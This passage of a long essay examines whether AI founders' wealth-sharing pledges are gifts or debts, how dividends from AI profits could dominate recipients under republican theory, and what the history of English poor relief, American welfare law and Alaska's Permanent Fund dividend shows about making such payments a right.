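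One of Cordelli's two grounds for reparation is that the rich benefit when governments cut public services. They pay less tax and can buy schooling and health care privately, while the poor lose services they were entitled to. This may be true of the rich in general, but an AI founder whose fortune is three years old may have gained little from cuts made decades ago. Allais also thinks that people who benefit from an unjust distribution are often not responsible for it.

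The other ground is that citizens of a democracy are liable for what their government does in their name, even if they voted against it. That would include both a founder who has campaigned for higher taxes and the nurse. The founder can afford to pay much more, and states often divide shared costs by ability to pay, so this ground could justify a larger contribution from the founder. But the ability to help at little cost is also the usual reason for a duty of beneficence, so the founder's wealth can't by itself show that the contribution repays a debt.

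If the founder does owe reparation, the founder's tastes shouldn't determine how it is spent, and Cordelli thinks the recipients' preferences shouldn't either. In her view, donors should try to bring people up to the minimum that justice requires, starting with urgent needs such as primary education and maternal care.

One practical objection is that donors who can't choose will give less. That is a good reason to let them choose if their donations are gifts, but a reason to make payment compulsory if the donations are debts. Cordelli favors some public control, such as limiting tax deductions to causes that meet the demands of justice. In a later chapter, *The Duties of Private Donors*, she calls the duty transitional because public institutions should eventually take it over.

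Cordelli makes a good case that rich people in an unjust state owe something to fellow citizens who lack the basics. The argument doesn't show that they owe their whole fortunes, and it offers no way to calculate the amount.

### If the holdings are just

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people are entitled to whatever they acquired fairly or received through voluntary transfers, however unequal the result. He denied that ownership depends on first having just institutions. In his example, a million fans each pay an extra 25 cents to see the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain play. He ends up with $250,000, and nobody has grounds for complaint. An AI company may look similar if its investors, employees and customers all dealt with it willingly. On this view, its founders could keep everything or give it to anyone they liked.

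Narveson (2004), in *Welfare and Wealth, Poverty and Justice in Today's World*, makes a similar argument about global inequality. He denies that people have a strong general duty to correct disparities of wealth, and argues that a morality based on everyone's interests would give people substantial freedoms but not substantial entitlements to help. He thinks trade would do more for the poor than aid.

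A libertarian could still conclude that a developer owes a great deal of money, but would first need evidence that the company had wronged someone or broken an agreement. Nozick's principle of rectification requires people to correct holdings that came from theft, fraud or force, and he allowed that past injustices might be great enough to justify a more extensive state for a while. Gilabert points out that philosophers who recognize no basic duty to help others can still accept duties to compensate people for earlier deprivations and to keep promises.

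### Making aid compulsory

Peter Singer argued in 1972 that giving can be obligatory, and his argument does not assume that the rich hold anyone else's property. Someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond must wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer saw no morally relevant difference between that child and a child dying of poverty far away. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philanthropy* (2024) explains, the argument implies that people should keep giving until they are only slightly better off than those they help. The duty arises because one person is in need and another can help, whether or not the helper contributed to the need.

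By Singer's standard, a founder who gives away $8 billion of a $10 billion fortune is still doing wrong by keeping the rest. In *Contractualism and Poverty Relief*, Gilabert (2007) contrasts this view with a more lenient principle from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, which requires people to relieve someone's dire plight when the sacrifice is slight or moderate, taking into account what they have already given. That might excuse the founder, although someone with $2 billion left could give up another billion without much hardship.

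On Singer's view, the founder has a strict duty to give, but no particular recipient is entitled to a particular amount. Allen Buchanan argued in 1987 that this need not stop a legislature from enforcing the duty. Duties of aid are often vague only because no institution has specified them. Once a law sets out who must pay and who will receive help, the state can enforce the duty to some degree, even if the recipients have no individual right to the money. A government could therefore tax an AI windfall to help the unemployed without first proving that the public already owned part of it.

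Gilabert is only partly persuaded. He suggests that people may have rights to some of the public goods that Buchanan says they have no right to, such as clean air and national defense. He also notes that laws leave some discretion, since officials still have to choose among possible programs. But neither point shows that a government can justify a tax only if the money is already owed, so people who see sharing AI wealth as charity can still support taxing it.

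### How much room is left for charity?

In 2001, Will Kymlicka went further than Buchanan and argued that justice leaves little role for charity. People need a standard of fair shares to know who should give, how much, and to whom, and a theory of justice provides one. In his view, giving what that standard requires is not generosity, and giving beyond it is more like a personal project than a moral duty.

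Kymlicka thinks citizens should work for just institutions first and treat private giving as second best, because donors don't coordinate well and tend to prefer people of their own religion or ethnic group. On this view, a developer would do more by supporting an effective tax on its own profits than by making grants. The proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic for public wealth funds and basic income would be more impressive if the companies also backed specific laws that would cost them money.

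The Stanford Encyclopedia entry objects that this idea of charity is too narrow. A donor to a museum is not relieving injustice, but many people would call the gift good and philanthropic.

Daniel Halliday and Matthew Harding would keep most justice work out of the charity sector. A developer's foundation could then pay for telescopes and orchestras, while the state supported people who lost their jobs to AI. Cordelli thinks that, until governments improve, philanthropy should instead concentrate on what people are owed. A strict division would be best where the state does its part. Where it doesn't, unemployed people need help now, and it would be strange to tell a foundation with billions of dollars to buy a telescope instead. But if foundations provide that help for years, governments may feel less pressure to provide it themselves.

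### When is a developer's pledge a gift?

A founder's pledge is purely a gift only if the founder fully owns everything promised. Full ownership requires that the company obtained its resources fairly and compensated anyone it wrongfully harmed. Rawls and Cordelli would add that fair institutions must already have collected the founder's share of the cost of providing for others. Nozick would reject this condition. The public may also have a claim to compensation for bearing risk, or to a share of the gains that come from luck in the AI race or from humanity's inherited knowledge.

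Part of a fortune can be owed to others as a matter of justice while the rest is the owner's to keep or give away. Suppose a founder has $10 billion, owes $2 billion of it, and gives away $8 billion under an 80% pledge. If $2 billion of that goes to the people who are owed it, the other $6 billion is a very generous gift. If all $8 billion goes to a space telescope, the founder has kept the pledge but still owes the remaining $2 billion. A founder who gave $9 billion to the telescope would look more generous but would have only $1 billion left to pay the $2 billion debt.

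Companies need slightly different treatment from foundations because a company's directors are giving away money that might otherwise have benefited its shareholders. Even investors in a public benefit corporation have not necessarily agreed to give away half the profits.

The directors of the OpenAI Foundation do not own its shares, and their wide discretion over grants comes from their office. It would be wrong to thank them as though they had given their own money.

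### Does a promise create a claim?

A founder who promises to share a fortune may then owe that share to others, even if the fortune was at first entirely the founder's own. Davis (2024) defends a minimalist view of duties to aid strangers, but makes an exception for duties that people voluntarily accept. Valentini similarly says that a treaty of mutual aid would uncontroversially entitle its signatories to help after a disaster. Philosophers can accept this argument whether they side with Nozick or Cordelli.

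Mill counted breaking faith with someone as an injustice, including by disappointing expectations one had raised "knowingly and voluntarily", though he allowed that a stronger obligation could override a promise. Gilabert thinks that a promise to repay a loan is a good candidate for a duty of justice, but that a promise to phone a friend about going to the cinema is not. A public pledge of billions of dollars is closer to the loan in importance. But a founder who says "I hope to give most of this away" may only be reporting an intention rather than making a promise.

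A promise must also be made to someone. Suppose an engineer turns down a better-paid job because a company's founders have pledged their fortunes to good causes. If they drop the pledge, she can complain that they misled her, but she can't demand the money for herself. If the founders made the promise only to one another, each could hold the others to it, but they could also all agree to drop it, and nobody outside the group would have a say.

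A promise to "humanity" makes it much harder to say who holds the claim. A person who receives a promise can normally insist on it or release the promisor, but humanity has no agreed way of doing either. Mill was suspicious of the idea that "mankind generally" has a right to all the good that people can do, because it would turn all generosity into debt. A pledge avoids that problem because it covers only what the founder chose to promise. But dividing $8 billion equally would give each person in the world about one dollar, which is surely not what most founders have in mind.

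Gilabert's treatment of Gillian's choice suggests a better answer. Each person could demand that the founder take people like them into account, and everyone could complain if the founder gave nothing, but no one could demand a particular payment. A founder who promised to benefit humanity could then choose malaria research over help for the unemployed, but would break the promise by spending everything on parks in San Francisco.

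People could have a claim under a pledge before anyone had worked out how to divide the money. Valentini gives the example of a car accident with several people at fault. The victim has a right to compensation before a court decides how much each of them must pay. People with a claim under a pledge would need some body to press it for them.

OpenAI's cap on investors' returns shows why it matters who holds the claim to returns above the cap. The investors and the nonprofit could renegotiate a promise that was only between them. But if OpenAI had promised those returns to humanity, the nonprofit's board could release the company from that promise only if it had authority to act for humanity.

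A pledge gives others a claim only to what the founder promised. If it specifies a percentage but no recipients, the founder must give the money but may still choose where it goes. Gilabert suggests enforcing duties of this kind by requiring people to show at set times that they have chosen one of the permitted ways to help, or face a penalty. A founder might have to publish each year how many shares they had given away and to whom. Whoever writes the rule would need to decide whether shares count once they are in a foundation that the founder runs, because the founder can no longer spend them on personal purchases but can still decide who gets them.

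## Does living on a developer's generosity make people unfree?

Republicanism, a school of political philosophy, holds that a founder's power to decide who gets the money can make the recipients unfree, even if the founder always uses it kindly. The school is named after the ancient Roman republic, not the American party.

### The kindly master

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates the idea with a well-meaning slave owner who mostly leaves his slaves alone, though the law lets him whip them whenever he likes. If people are free to the extent that nobody obstructs their choices (freedom as non-interference), these slaves are fairly free, and freer than a cruel owner's slaves. On this view, a slave who learns to humor the owner becomes freer, because the owner then interferes less.

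Republicans find these conclusions absurd. They think freedom is non-domination. A person is dominated when someone else can interfere in their life without having to answer for it, even if that someone never does. The kind owner's slaves are better off than the cruel owner's, but they still have a master. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery, wrote that he hated slavery itself and "not its mere incidents".

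Philip Pettit has done more than anyone else to develop this view. His *Domination and Subordination* (2026) describes an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but chooses not to. The worker can say anything, but only because the employer permits it.

Mary Wollstonecraft made a similar complaint in *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792), arguing that a wife should not be "dependent on her husband's bounty for her subsistence". She thought dependence damaged character, because women who had to please a man to eat learned charm and cunning instead of judgment. A generous husband doesn't solve this, since his wife still has to keep him generous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Wollstonecraft, Mill and the social reformer Jane Addams among the thinkers who questioned the domination that giving can create.

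Pettit thinks that power over someone makes that person unfree only if it affects basic liberties, such as choosing where to live, whom to associate with and what to say. People pass his "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear one another's power or defer to it. Someone who can impose only trivial penalties may give others no such reason.

### With a wage and without one

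Frank Lovett, another republican, set out more exact conditions for domination in a 2010 book. It can arise only in what he calls a social relationship, where one side's best choice depends on how the other behaves. The weaker side must also depend on the relationship, and the stronger side must have more power and be able to use it arbitrarily.

Lovett measures dependency by how much a person would lose by leaving the relationship. In *Lovett's Conception of Non-Domination and Its Implications for Distributive Justice*, Cotton gives the example of an independently wealthy employee, whom a boss cannot dominate because the employee could easily do without the job. Power is arbitrary when it is not constrained by effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone concerned knows about. Arbitrary power can still be predictable, since a slave may know exactly what angers the owner.

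Lovett later dropped the requirement of unequal power, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of theories of domination, after Andreas Schmidt pointed out that two equally matched gunslingers can each kill the other at will. The change hardly matters for AI dividends, because one recipient can do almost nothing to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The relevant factors are how much the recipient depends on the money and how freely the payer can stop it.

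Suppose the warehouse worker in Ohio earns $40,000 a year and receives another $1,000 from AI profits. Losing the payment would cut her income by about 2.4%. A company that had only announced the payments could stop them at any time, but she would have little reason to be careful about what she said about the company. A contract, a foundation grant or a statute would make the money safer without making her much freer. Her boss, who controls the other $40,000, is a more likely source of domination. A larger dividend would make it easier for her to quit, so it might make her freer overall even if the company could withdraw it.

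Now suppose that machines do the warehouse work and nobody will pay for anything else she can do. A thousand dollars would keep one person at the federal poverty line for about three weeks, so suppose the payment has also risen to $20,000 and is all she has. If she left the arrangement, she could no longer pay for food or rent, whatever its legal form.

If the payment is (a), a company's announcement, the company can stop it for any reason, including something she wrote about its data center. The managers may be decent people who would never do that, which makes this very close to the case of the kindly master, but Lovett and Pettit both deny that self-restraint reduces domination.

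Under (b), an enforceable lifetime contract would take that power away for as long as the company could pay, provided the contract named her and did not just happen to benefit her.

With (c), a foundation's grant, the power returns whenever the agreement comes up for renewal. The foundation's charitable purpose is a publicly known goal, which makes the power somewhat less arbitrary on Lovett's account, but a purpose as broad as benefiting all of humanity would allow almost any decision about her. If the nonprofit that passes on the money can also choose its clients, she has to please both organizations.

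Under (d), a statute, only the legislature could cut her off at will, and she has a vote in choosing it.

If a woman in Nairobi were also paid under the American statute, Lovett and Pettit would disagree about whether she was subject to arbitrary power. Lovett thinks publicly known and reliably enforced rules are enough to stop power from being arbitrary, while Pettit thinks the people under the power must also share in controlling it. On Pettit's view, her position would be like that of the American colonists before independence. England governed them lightly, but Joseph Priestley argued that if it had the power to take one penny from them, it could take their last.

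Lovett accepts that his view has an awkward consequence. If a ruling group writes down its privileges and lets independent judges enforce them, its power becomes less arbitrary, although the society is still unjust. A dividend law could similarly exclude everyone who had ever joined a union, and officials could apply it with perfect consistency. Pettit's condition better explains what would be wrong with that law, though a person could also object to it simply as unfair.

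### Is stopping a gift interference?

Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, gives an example that suggests a donor who stops giving has interfered with nobody. In a society where drivers sometimes give lifts to hitchhikers, refusing someone a lift doesn't seem to interfere with that person's choices. A company that ended a voluntary dividend could likewise say that it had only stopped helping.

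Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* (2023) treats interference as invading someone's body or property, or leaving them with worse choices than they are entitled to. On that definition, stopping a dividend interferes with people only if they were entitled to it. The argument about freedom would then depend on first settling what the developers owe.

Pettit's definition is broader. Someone interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these things. Attaching a penalty to an option counts as replacing it. If the company cuts off its critics, a recipient who could criticize it and keep her income can now criticize it only by giving up that income. The employer in Pettit's example has the same kind of power. Firing someone for a political opinion penalizes the opinion, even if the employer never owed the worker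 a job.

Pettit also doesn't count it as domination when people defer to someone in the hope of patronage. So a foundation doesn't dominate a stranger who applies for a first grant, but it may dominate someone who has lived on its money for ten years. This distinction is sensible, although nobody can say exactly when a repeated gift becomes something a person can count on. It also suggests that the power to punish particular recipients is worse than the power to stop giving altogether. A company that ended everyone's payments because it had run out of money would cause great hardship, but it wouldn't be penalizing anyone for their choices.

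Republicans also worry that others can take advantage of people who need gifts. Someone with no income may accept almost any contract. Pettit therefore wants welfare laws to support people who lack resources, including those whose hard-earned skills a new technology has made redundant. He directs the complaint at the state because the state can put things right, even if no one is to blame. On this view, a developer may do nothing wrong by supporting the unemployed, but a state that leaves them to rely on the developer has failed them.

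### Competing donors and binding trusts

People might be freer if ten AI companies paid dividends instead of one. Cotton describes a busy station newsstand where neither the seller nor the buyer can push the other around, because each could easily deal with someone else. Similarly, if nine companies would immediately take on anyone the tenth dropped, a recipient would lose nothing by offending one of them. But a donor, unlike a newspaper seller who wants more customers, has little to gain from more dependents.

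The companies might also agree about whom to exclude. *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* argues that capitalists dominate workers even when workers can easily leave a particular firm, and even when a basic income lets them stop working. One could similarly argue that recipients are free of each donor but not of donors as a group. Pettit would accept this only if the donors could act together. In his example, hostile racists in a café dominate a newcomer if each knows the others would back him in telling the newcomer to leave. Companies that shared a blacklist of critics would dominate recipients in the same way, but merely giving money in the same country would not be enough.

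A binding trust is more promising. Suppose a founder irrevocably transfers shares to a trust that must pay a fixed list of people equal amounts each year. If courts enforce the terms, the founder can no longer cut anyone off. The founder has then voluntarily done what republicans want, which is to reduce a master's power rather than make the master kinder.

If the terms let the founder replace the trustees or amend the list, the founder keeps the old power. If the trustees decide each year who is "in need", they acquire much of that power, unless recipients can challenge their decisions. Fixed terms avoid both problems, but they let the founder's choices govern people's lives for decades. Lovett could accept that more easily than Pettit, who would want the recipients to have some control over the terms.

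### Kolodny's doubts about domination

Kolodny thinks concerns about domination are an "unstable amalgam" of a wish for protection against invasion and an objection to social hierarchy. He also thinks republicans worry too much about what could happen. If the mere ability to interfere is enough for domination, then everyone is always dominated, because some group of other people could always join together to overpower them. Even a state that protected people from such groups would have the same ability.

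Pettit replies by distinguishing a power that somebody has from one that somebody might acquire. Strangers who could form a gang have no power over anyone until they organize and know what they can do together. The reply works well for AI dividends, because the payer is a particular organization that knows it can stop the payments, and so already has power over the people who receive them.

It is harder to say how much the likelihood of interference should matter. *Being Free, Feeling Free* describes the objection that freedom depends on how probable interference is, not on whether it is possible. A foundation that has paid on time for fifty years may seem less threatening than a legislature that cuts the dividend every other year. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit answer that they care about probability too, because institutions should make non-domination as probable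 as possible. But that answer still favors a properly controlled legislature over a reliable but uncontrolled foundation. A recipient who mainly wants to pay her rent could reasonably prefer the foundation. Republicans can admit this, since freedom needn't be the only thing worth having.

Kolodny would focus on subordination, which means ranking below another person in a social hierarchy. It arises when the stronger person uses or welcomes power over the weaker, or when the weaker person submits to that power, for example by feeling indebted when it is used kindly. This could explain why dividends that carry a founder's name and an expectation of thanks are uncomfortable to receive. Kolodny doesn't think anyone can rank below an organization, so recipients could rank below a foundation's directors but not below the foundation.

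Pettit objects that this account gives too much importance to attitudes. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife Nora. Pettit argues that on Kolodny's view, Torvald could end her subordination through goodwill alone, and Nora could end it by refusing to submit. If she submitted, she would then be partly to blame for her own subordination. It would be harsh to blame a woman in the same way for being polite to the company that pays her rent. Kolodny wants the law to protect spouses and employees, so he and Pettit disagree more about why people need such laws than about which laws to have.

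### When the state pays

A state can also stop a dividend, and republicans have never assumed that public money makes people free. Cotton quotes an early passage in which Pettit's list of the victims of domination includes a welfare claimant who depends on a counter clerk's whim for her children's meal vouchers.

Pettit identifies three powers that a constitution has to control: trapping people in the country, treating like cases differently, and choosing general laws without regard to what citizens think. For dividend recipients, unequal treatment is the most obvious danger. The usual protections are general rules published in advance and courts that the government doesn't control. They won't stop a legislature from passing a bad rule that applies to everyone, so citizens also need to be able to vote governments out and to contest decisions in court, in the media and on the streets.

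Nobody wins every vote, so Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test". People who lose should have good reason to think they lost through the proper working of a fair system, and not necessarily because the authorities were hostile to them. Suppose a legislature, after a proper debate, halves everyone's dividend to pay for hospitals. The woman in Ohio may be furious, but she can put it down to bad luck, which she could not do if the legislature had halved the dividend only in counties that voted for the opposition.

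Kolodny objects that a people strong enough to control the state could dominate any individual. Pettit compares citizens to drivers, who avoid collisions by following the same rules but have no shared plan for attacking cyclists. Likewise, voters can remove a government but cannot cut off one person's dividend. The comparison is less reassuring for unpopular groups, because voters can elect a party that promises to stop paying immigrants. The independent courts would have to restrain the majority as well as officials.

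Critics also doubt that citizens meaningfully control modern states, since one vote among millions decides almost nothing. A republican could say that each person needs only a fair share of control, but the Stanford survey points out that this brings a moral idea, fairness, into a definition that Pettit wanted to keep free of moral judgments. Actual governments only partly meet his conditions. Even so, a recipient who can appeal, sue and vote has protections that a foundation's recipients usually lack.

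### The power to refuse work

Some republicans want the state to pay everyone an unconditional basic income. Pettit made a case for this in 2007, and the anthology *Basic Income* (Widerquist, Vanderborght and colleagues, 2013) includes a chapter by him on a republican right to basic income. A worker with a secure income can leave an abusive employer without turning to charity. Lovett favors a basic income for similar reasons. An unconditional payment also leaves welfare officials with less to decide, so claimants have less reason to fear them.

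Karl Widerquist's theory of freedom centers on the power to refuse work. People who own no land or capital generally have to work for those who do, because property law prevents them from using the resources they need to support themselves. Their agreement to take a job is therefore not fully voluntary. An income large enough to live on would let them say no, and employers would have to offer better terms. The Stanford Basic Income Lab cites Pettit and Widerquist for the claim that a basic income could improve people's bargaining power.

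Cotton doubts that non-domination leads to a basic income. A government could instead ban employment contracts that let bosses dominate workers, and he thinks choosing between these policies requires some further value, such as equality. Jubb (2008) argues in *Basic Income, Republican Freedom, and Effective Market Power* that a basic income would not be enough to protect republican freedom, even if the labor market required one. Lovett calls setting the amount "a more difficult problem than one might expect", in a remark quoted by BIEN, a network that promotes discussion of basic income.

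A more serious difficulty for AI dividends is that the power to refuse work is worth little when nobody is offering any. Cotton complains that Lovett's theory seems to ignore needy people who have nothing to trade. Suppose a company pays everyone the same amount, and nothing the woman in Ohio does could affect whether it continues. She and the company are then not in a social relationship as Lovett defines it, which leads to the strange result that the company doesn't dominate her even though it could end all the payments tomorrow. Pettit's account avoids this result if the company could also single her out, because it depends on what the company can do to her and not on whether she can influence it.

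### When nobody needs people's work

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that if machines replaced most workers, people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any sudden takeover by AI. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them, and this gives people bargaining power. A union's threat to strike has force only if the employer needs its members, and a government funded by AI profits depends less on its taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose power relative to AI-run businesses even if a basic income kept them comfortable.

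Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares this future to countries that live on oil, whose rulers can neglect schools and ordinary living standards because the revenue doesn't come from citizens' work. Drago and Laine recall Adam Smith's remark that we don't owe our dinner to the butcher's benevolence, since the butcher wants our money. Once people have no work to sell, they may have to rely on benevolence after all. In the best case Drago and Laine describe, society resembles a richer, more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but people without capital have almost no chance of changing the wider world.

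This future may be a long way off. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a forecast that puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. Drago acknowledged on the Limitless Podcast that losing economic leverage doesn't guarantee neglect. Rich democracies already spend heavily on retired people who will never work again, partly because retired people vote. Drago and Laine suggest that people without jobs might spend their free time on politics. The comparison with oil is also disputed. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that, over the long run, relying on oil and minerals had not made countries more authoritarian.

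These are good reasons to doubt that neglect is inevitable, but several of them assume that votes will still influence governments. Governments have also had to worry about whether soldiers would obey orders to suppress the public. Drago and Laine point out that an AI army could act with the cooperation of fewer people.

The statute was the safest of the four forms for the woman in Ohio because she could sue the agency and vote against her legislators. If the state drew most of its revenue from two or three AI companies, she could still vote, but her legislators would have good reason to defer to those companies.

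## How did poor relief become a right, and what does that show about AI dividends?

The protection that a statute would give the woman in Ohio is fairly new. People on poor relief in Victorian England had almost none. A man who accepted relief lost his vote, and anyone officials turned away had few places to appeal. It took several changes to make relief a right.

### Relief in the English parish

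Under laws of 1598 and 1601, every English parish taxed local property to support its own poor. Overseers decided who got money, bread or work. If newcomers needed help, the parish could send them to the place where they legally belonged. But a poor person refused help could go to a magistrate, who could order the overseers to pay. Poor people who belonged to a parish thus had something close to a legal claim to relief, although local officials largely decided how much they received.

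In 1795, when bread was expensive, Berkshire magistrates meeting at Speenhamland went further and drew up a scale that tied a family's minimum income to the price of a loaf. When a gallon loaf cost one shilling, a laborer with a wife and two children needed 7s 6d a week, and the parish made up whatever his wages didn't cover. In *Citizenship and Social Class*, the sociologist T. H. Marshall (1950) called this, in effect, a guaranteed minimum wage with family allowances. He also thought it was bound to fail, partly because of its practical effects. Critics at the time believed that farmers cut wages knowing the parish would pay the difference. The economist Mark Blaug argued in 1963 that the evidence for this was weak, but the belief shaped the law that followed.

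In 1834 Parliament put poor relief under elected boards of guardians and a central commission, which tried to enforce two rules. The first, "less eligibility" ("eligible" meant desirable), required relief to leave an able-bodied pauper worse off than the poorest independent laborer. The guardians could hardly achieve this by giving paupers less food, because the poorest laborers were already close to hunger. Under the second rule, the workhouse test, able-bodied people could get help only by entering a workhouse, where they ate regularly but wore uniforms, did tedious work and lived apart from their spouses and children. Officials no longer had to judge who was truly desperate, because nobody else would accept these terms.

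In practice, most people on relief never entered a workhouse, because guardians found it cheaper to give old and sick people small sums at home. But Parliament had taken away most of the magistrates' power to order relief, so anyone the guardians refused had lost the best means of appeal.

Paupers also lost civic standing. They gave up their liberty in the workhouse, and anyone on relief lost the right to vote. As Marshall put it, the poor could press their claims only if they "ceased to be citizens in any true sense". The voting ban lasted until 1918. It affected few people at first, because fewer than one man in five could vote after the reform of 1832. It mattered more once Parliament gave many working men the vote in 1867 and 1884, because it took the vote from the people with the most reason to support better relief.

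### Paine's fifteen pounds

Thomas Paine had proposed a very different plan in *Agrarian Justice* (1797), 37 years before Parliament passed the 1834 law. He wanted a national fund to pay everyone £15 at age 21, enough to buy a cow and some tools, and £10 a year from age 50. Paine believed the earth had originally belonged to everyone, and that landowners owned only the improvements they had made to it. The payments would compensate people for losing their share.

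Paine took the prime minister's estimate of England's wealth, £1.3 billion, and assumed that all of it passed to new owners about every 30 years, so heirs would receive about £43.3 million a year. He would take a tenth of the £30 million that went to direct heirs and about a fifth of the £13.3 million that went to distant relatives and strangers, raising £5.67 million. Pensions for 400,000 people over 50 would cost £4 million. Grants to young people would cost £1.35 million, since he assumed that 90,000 would accept the money and another 10,000 would decline it. The remaining £317,000 would support about 31,700 disabled people under 50 at £10 each.

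Paine wanted the rich to get the money too, both to avoid "invidious distinctions" between recipients and because he thought the rich had lost the same inheritance as everyone else. "It is not charity but a right, not bounty but justice," he wrote. He admired some of the great private charities, but noted that a person could give away everything and still relieve very little of the misery. He also thought that doing justice shouldn't be left to individual choice.

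No government adopted the plan. Paine said its success would depend on whether it was just and on how many people had an interest in supporting it, but in England most of those people could not vote.

### Pensions without disgrace

The Old Age Pensions Act of 1908 gave up to five shillings a week to people aged 70 and over with low incomes. It kept some features of the Poor Law, including a means test, and for the first two years it excluded people who had recently taken poor relief. But statute now set the amount and conditions, and national taxes funded the pension. Pensioners collected it at the post office. Applicants refused by the local committee could appeal to a central authority, and the Act stated that nobody would lose the vote by taking a pension. In *Citizenship and Social Class*, Marshall suggests that "old age pensioner" marked people out as a class, much as "pauper" did, but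 without the shame.

William Beveridge's 1942 report proposed insuring the whole country against sickness, unemployment and old age. Everyone of working age would pay in, and people would draw benefits without a means test. Beveridge thought the British preferred benefits they had paid for to free allowances from the state. The Labour government elected in 1945 adopted most of the plan, and Parliament abolished the Poor Law in 1948.

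Kokkonen (2004), in *Sosiaaliset oikeudet ja sosiaalipolitiikka*, explains that Marshall saw such services as a social extension of liberal citizenship. Marshall divided citizenship into three kinds of rights, each of which he dated to a different century. Civil rights, such as free speech and the right to own property, took shape in the eighteenth century, and courts protected them. Political rights, above all the vote, spread in the nineteenth. Social rights came in the twentieth and ranged from basic economic security to a full share in the life of the society. Without them, the other rights could be worth little. Marshall pointed out that a right to property is a right to acquire it if you can, so a pauper told that he has the same property rights as a millionaire may think this a quibble. Social rights gave people a claim to a real income that didn't depend on the market value of their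 work.

Five features helped to turn relief into a right:

- **A statute** fixed the amount and the conditions, which local officials had largely decided under the Poor Law.
- **Eligibility by status** meant that people could qualify by proving their age or their record of contributions, and had less need to convince anyone that they were desperate.
- **Unchanged standing** let people claim without giving up their vote or their liberty.
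- **An appeal** took the dispute to someone other than the official who had refused them.
- **A national tax base** kept the money coming when a local factory closed, which under the old system raised a parish's costs just as its taxpayers became poorer.

Relief under the Poor Law of 1834 was also based on a statute and funded by a compulsory tax, so a legal duty to fund relief was not enough to give recipients a right to it.

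### From gratuity to entitlement in the United States

American paupers in the nineteenth century also forfeited civil and political rights in exchange for relief, according to *T. H. Marshall meets Pierre Bourdieu* (2008). Well into the twentieth century, American judges often treated public benefits as privileges that the government could withdraw more or less at will.

The Yale law professor Charles Reich attacked this view in "The New Property" (1964). He observed that more and more Americans depended on what he called government largess, which included licenses, contracts, public jobs and pensions as well as welfare. Officials could control what people said and did by threatening to withdraw these benefits. One of his examples was Ephram Nestor, who had paid Social Security taxes for about 19 years. The government deported Nestor in 1956 because he had belonged to the Communist Party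 in the 1930s, and stopped his pension. The Supreme Court upheld the loss of his pension in 1960. Reich argued that property had traditionally given people a zone of independence from the state, and that the law should protect important benefits in a similar way.

The U.S. Supreme Court moved some way towards Reich's view in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City could stop a family's welfare payments after seven days' notice. The family could send a written statement to a senior official, but could not appear in person or question witnesses until the payments had stopped. The Court ruled that the hearing had to come first, because people with nothing else to live on might be destitute by the time they won. Recipients had to be able to speak, bring a lawyer and challenge the witnesses, and an impartial official had to give reasons for the decision. Justice William Brennan, who cited Reich,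 wrote that welfare was "a matter of statutory entitlement for persons qualified to receive them", and "not mere charity".

Justice Hugo Black disagreed and called the payments gratuities. Ballotpedia's *Goldberg v. Kelly* quotes him as writing that it strained credulity to treat a promise of charity as the recipient's property when the government denied that the person qualified for it. He also thought judges were taking over legislators' work.

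The ruling protected people who met the existing rules, but Congress had created the entitlement by statute and remained free to change or end it. In 1996 Congress replaced the main program in the case, Aid to Families with Dependent Children, with fixed grants to the states. The new law required many recipients to work, generally limited families to five years of federally funded aid, and stated that it entitled no individual or family to assistance. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, summarize the typical finding that welfare reform raised employment and earnings but reduced families' total income, because they lost more in benefits than they gained in pay.

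### Alaska's dividend

Alaska is the closest example of how an AI dividend might work. In 1976, during an oil boom, its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar revenue into a Permanent Fund. The state invests the money and may spend the earnings, but it can't spend the principal without another amendment. The fund was worth $86.3 billion in early 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026).

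State law gives the dividend its own formula. Officials add up the fund's net income over five years, take 21% of the total, and divide half of that equally among eligible residents. If the fund earned $5 billion a year for five years, the formula would produce $2.625 billion, or $4,375 each for 600,000 people. Using five years of income keeps one bad year on the stock market from wiping out the payment.

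Nearly everyone who has lived in the state for a year qualifies, including children and permanent residents who aren't citizens. Jones and Marinescu note that people the state imprisoned for a felony during the previous year don't qualify. The legislature planned to pay long-standing residents more, but the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the plan in 1982, and all eligible residents have received equal amounts since.

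The payments have ranged from $331 in 1984 to $3,284 in 2022, which included $662 for energy costs. The dividend was $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, which *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* (Sabbatini, 2026) described as the lowest ever after inflation. The 2026 payment was $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs, which the state could afford because the Iran war had raised oil prices.

Even these sums have reduced poverty. Berman (2024) estimated in *A rising tide that lifts all boats* that the dividend had reduced the number of Alaskans in poverty by 20% to 40% since 1990. Among rural Indigenous Alaskans, it lowered the poverty rate from 28% to less than 22%. The effect has weakened somewhat since 2000 because the dividend has not kept up with prices.

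Jones and Marinescu found no sign that Alaska's dividend had reduced employment. Since nearly all Alaskans receive it, they compared the state after payments began in 1982 with a combination of other states that had resembled Alaska before then. The share of people working was about the same, but the share in part-time work was 1.8 percentage points higher in Alaska. Jones and Marinescu think some people may have worked less while the extra spending created jobs for others. A 2018 study by Feinberg and Kuehn found that larger dividends led people to work fewer hours, but it compared Alaskans with one another, so it could have missed any jobs that the spending created across the state.

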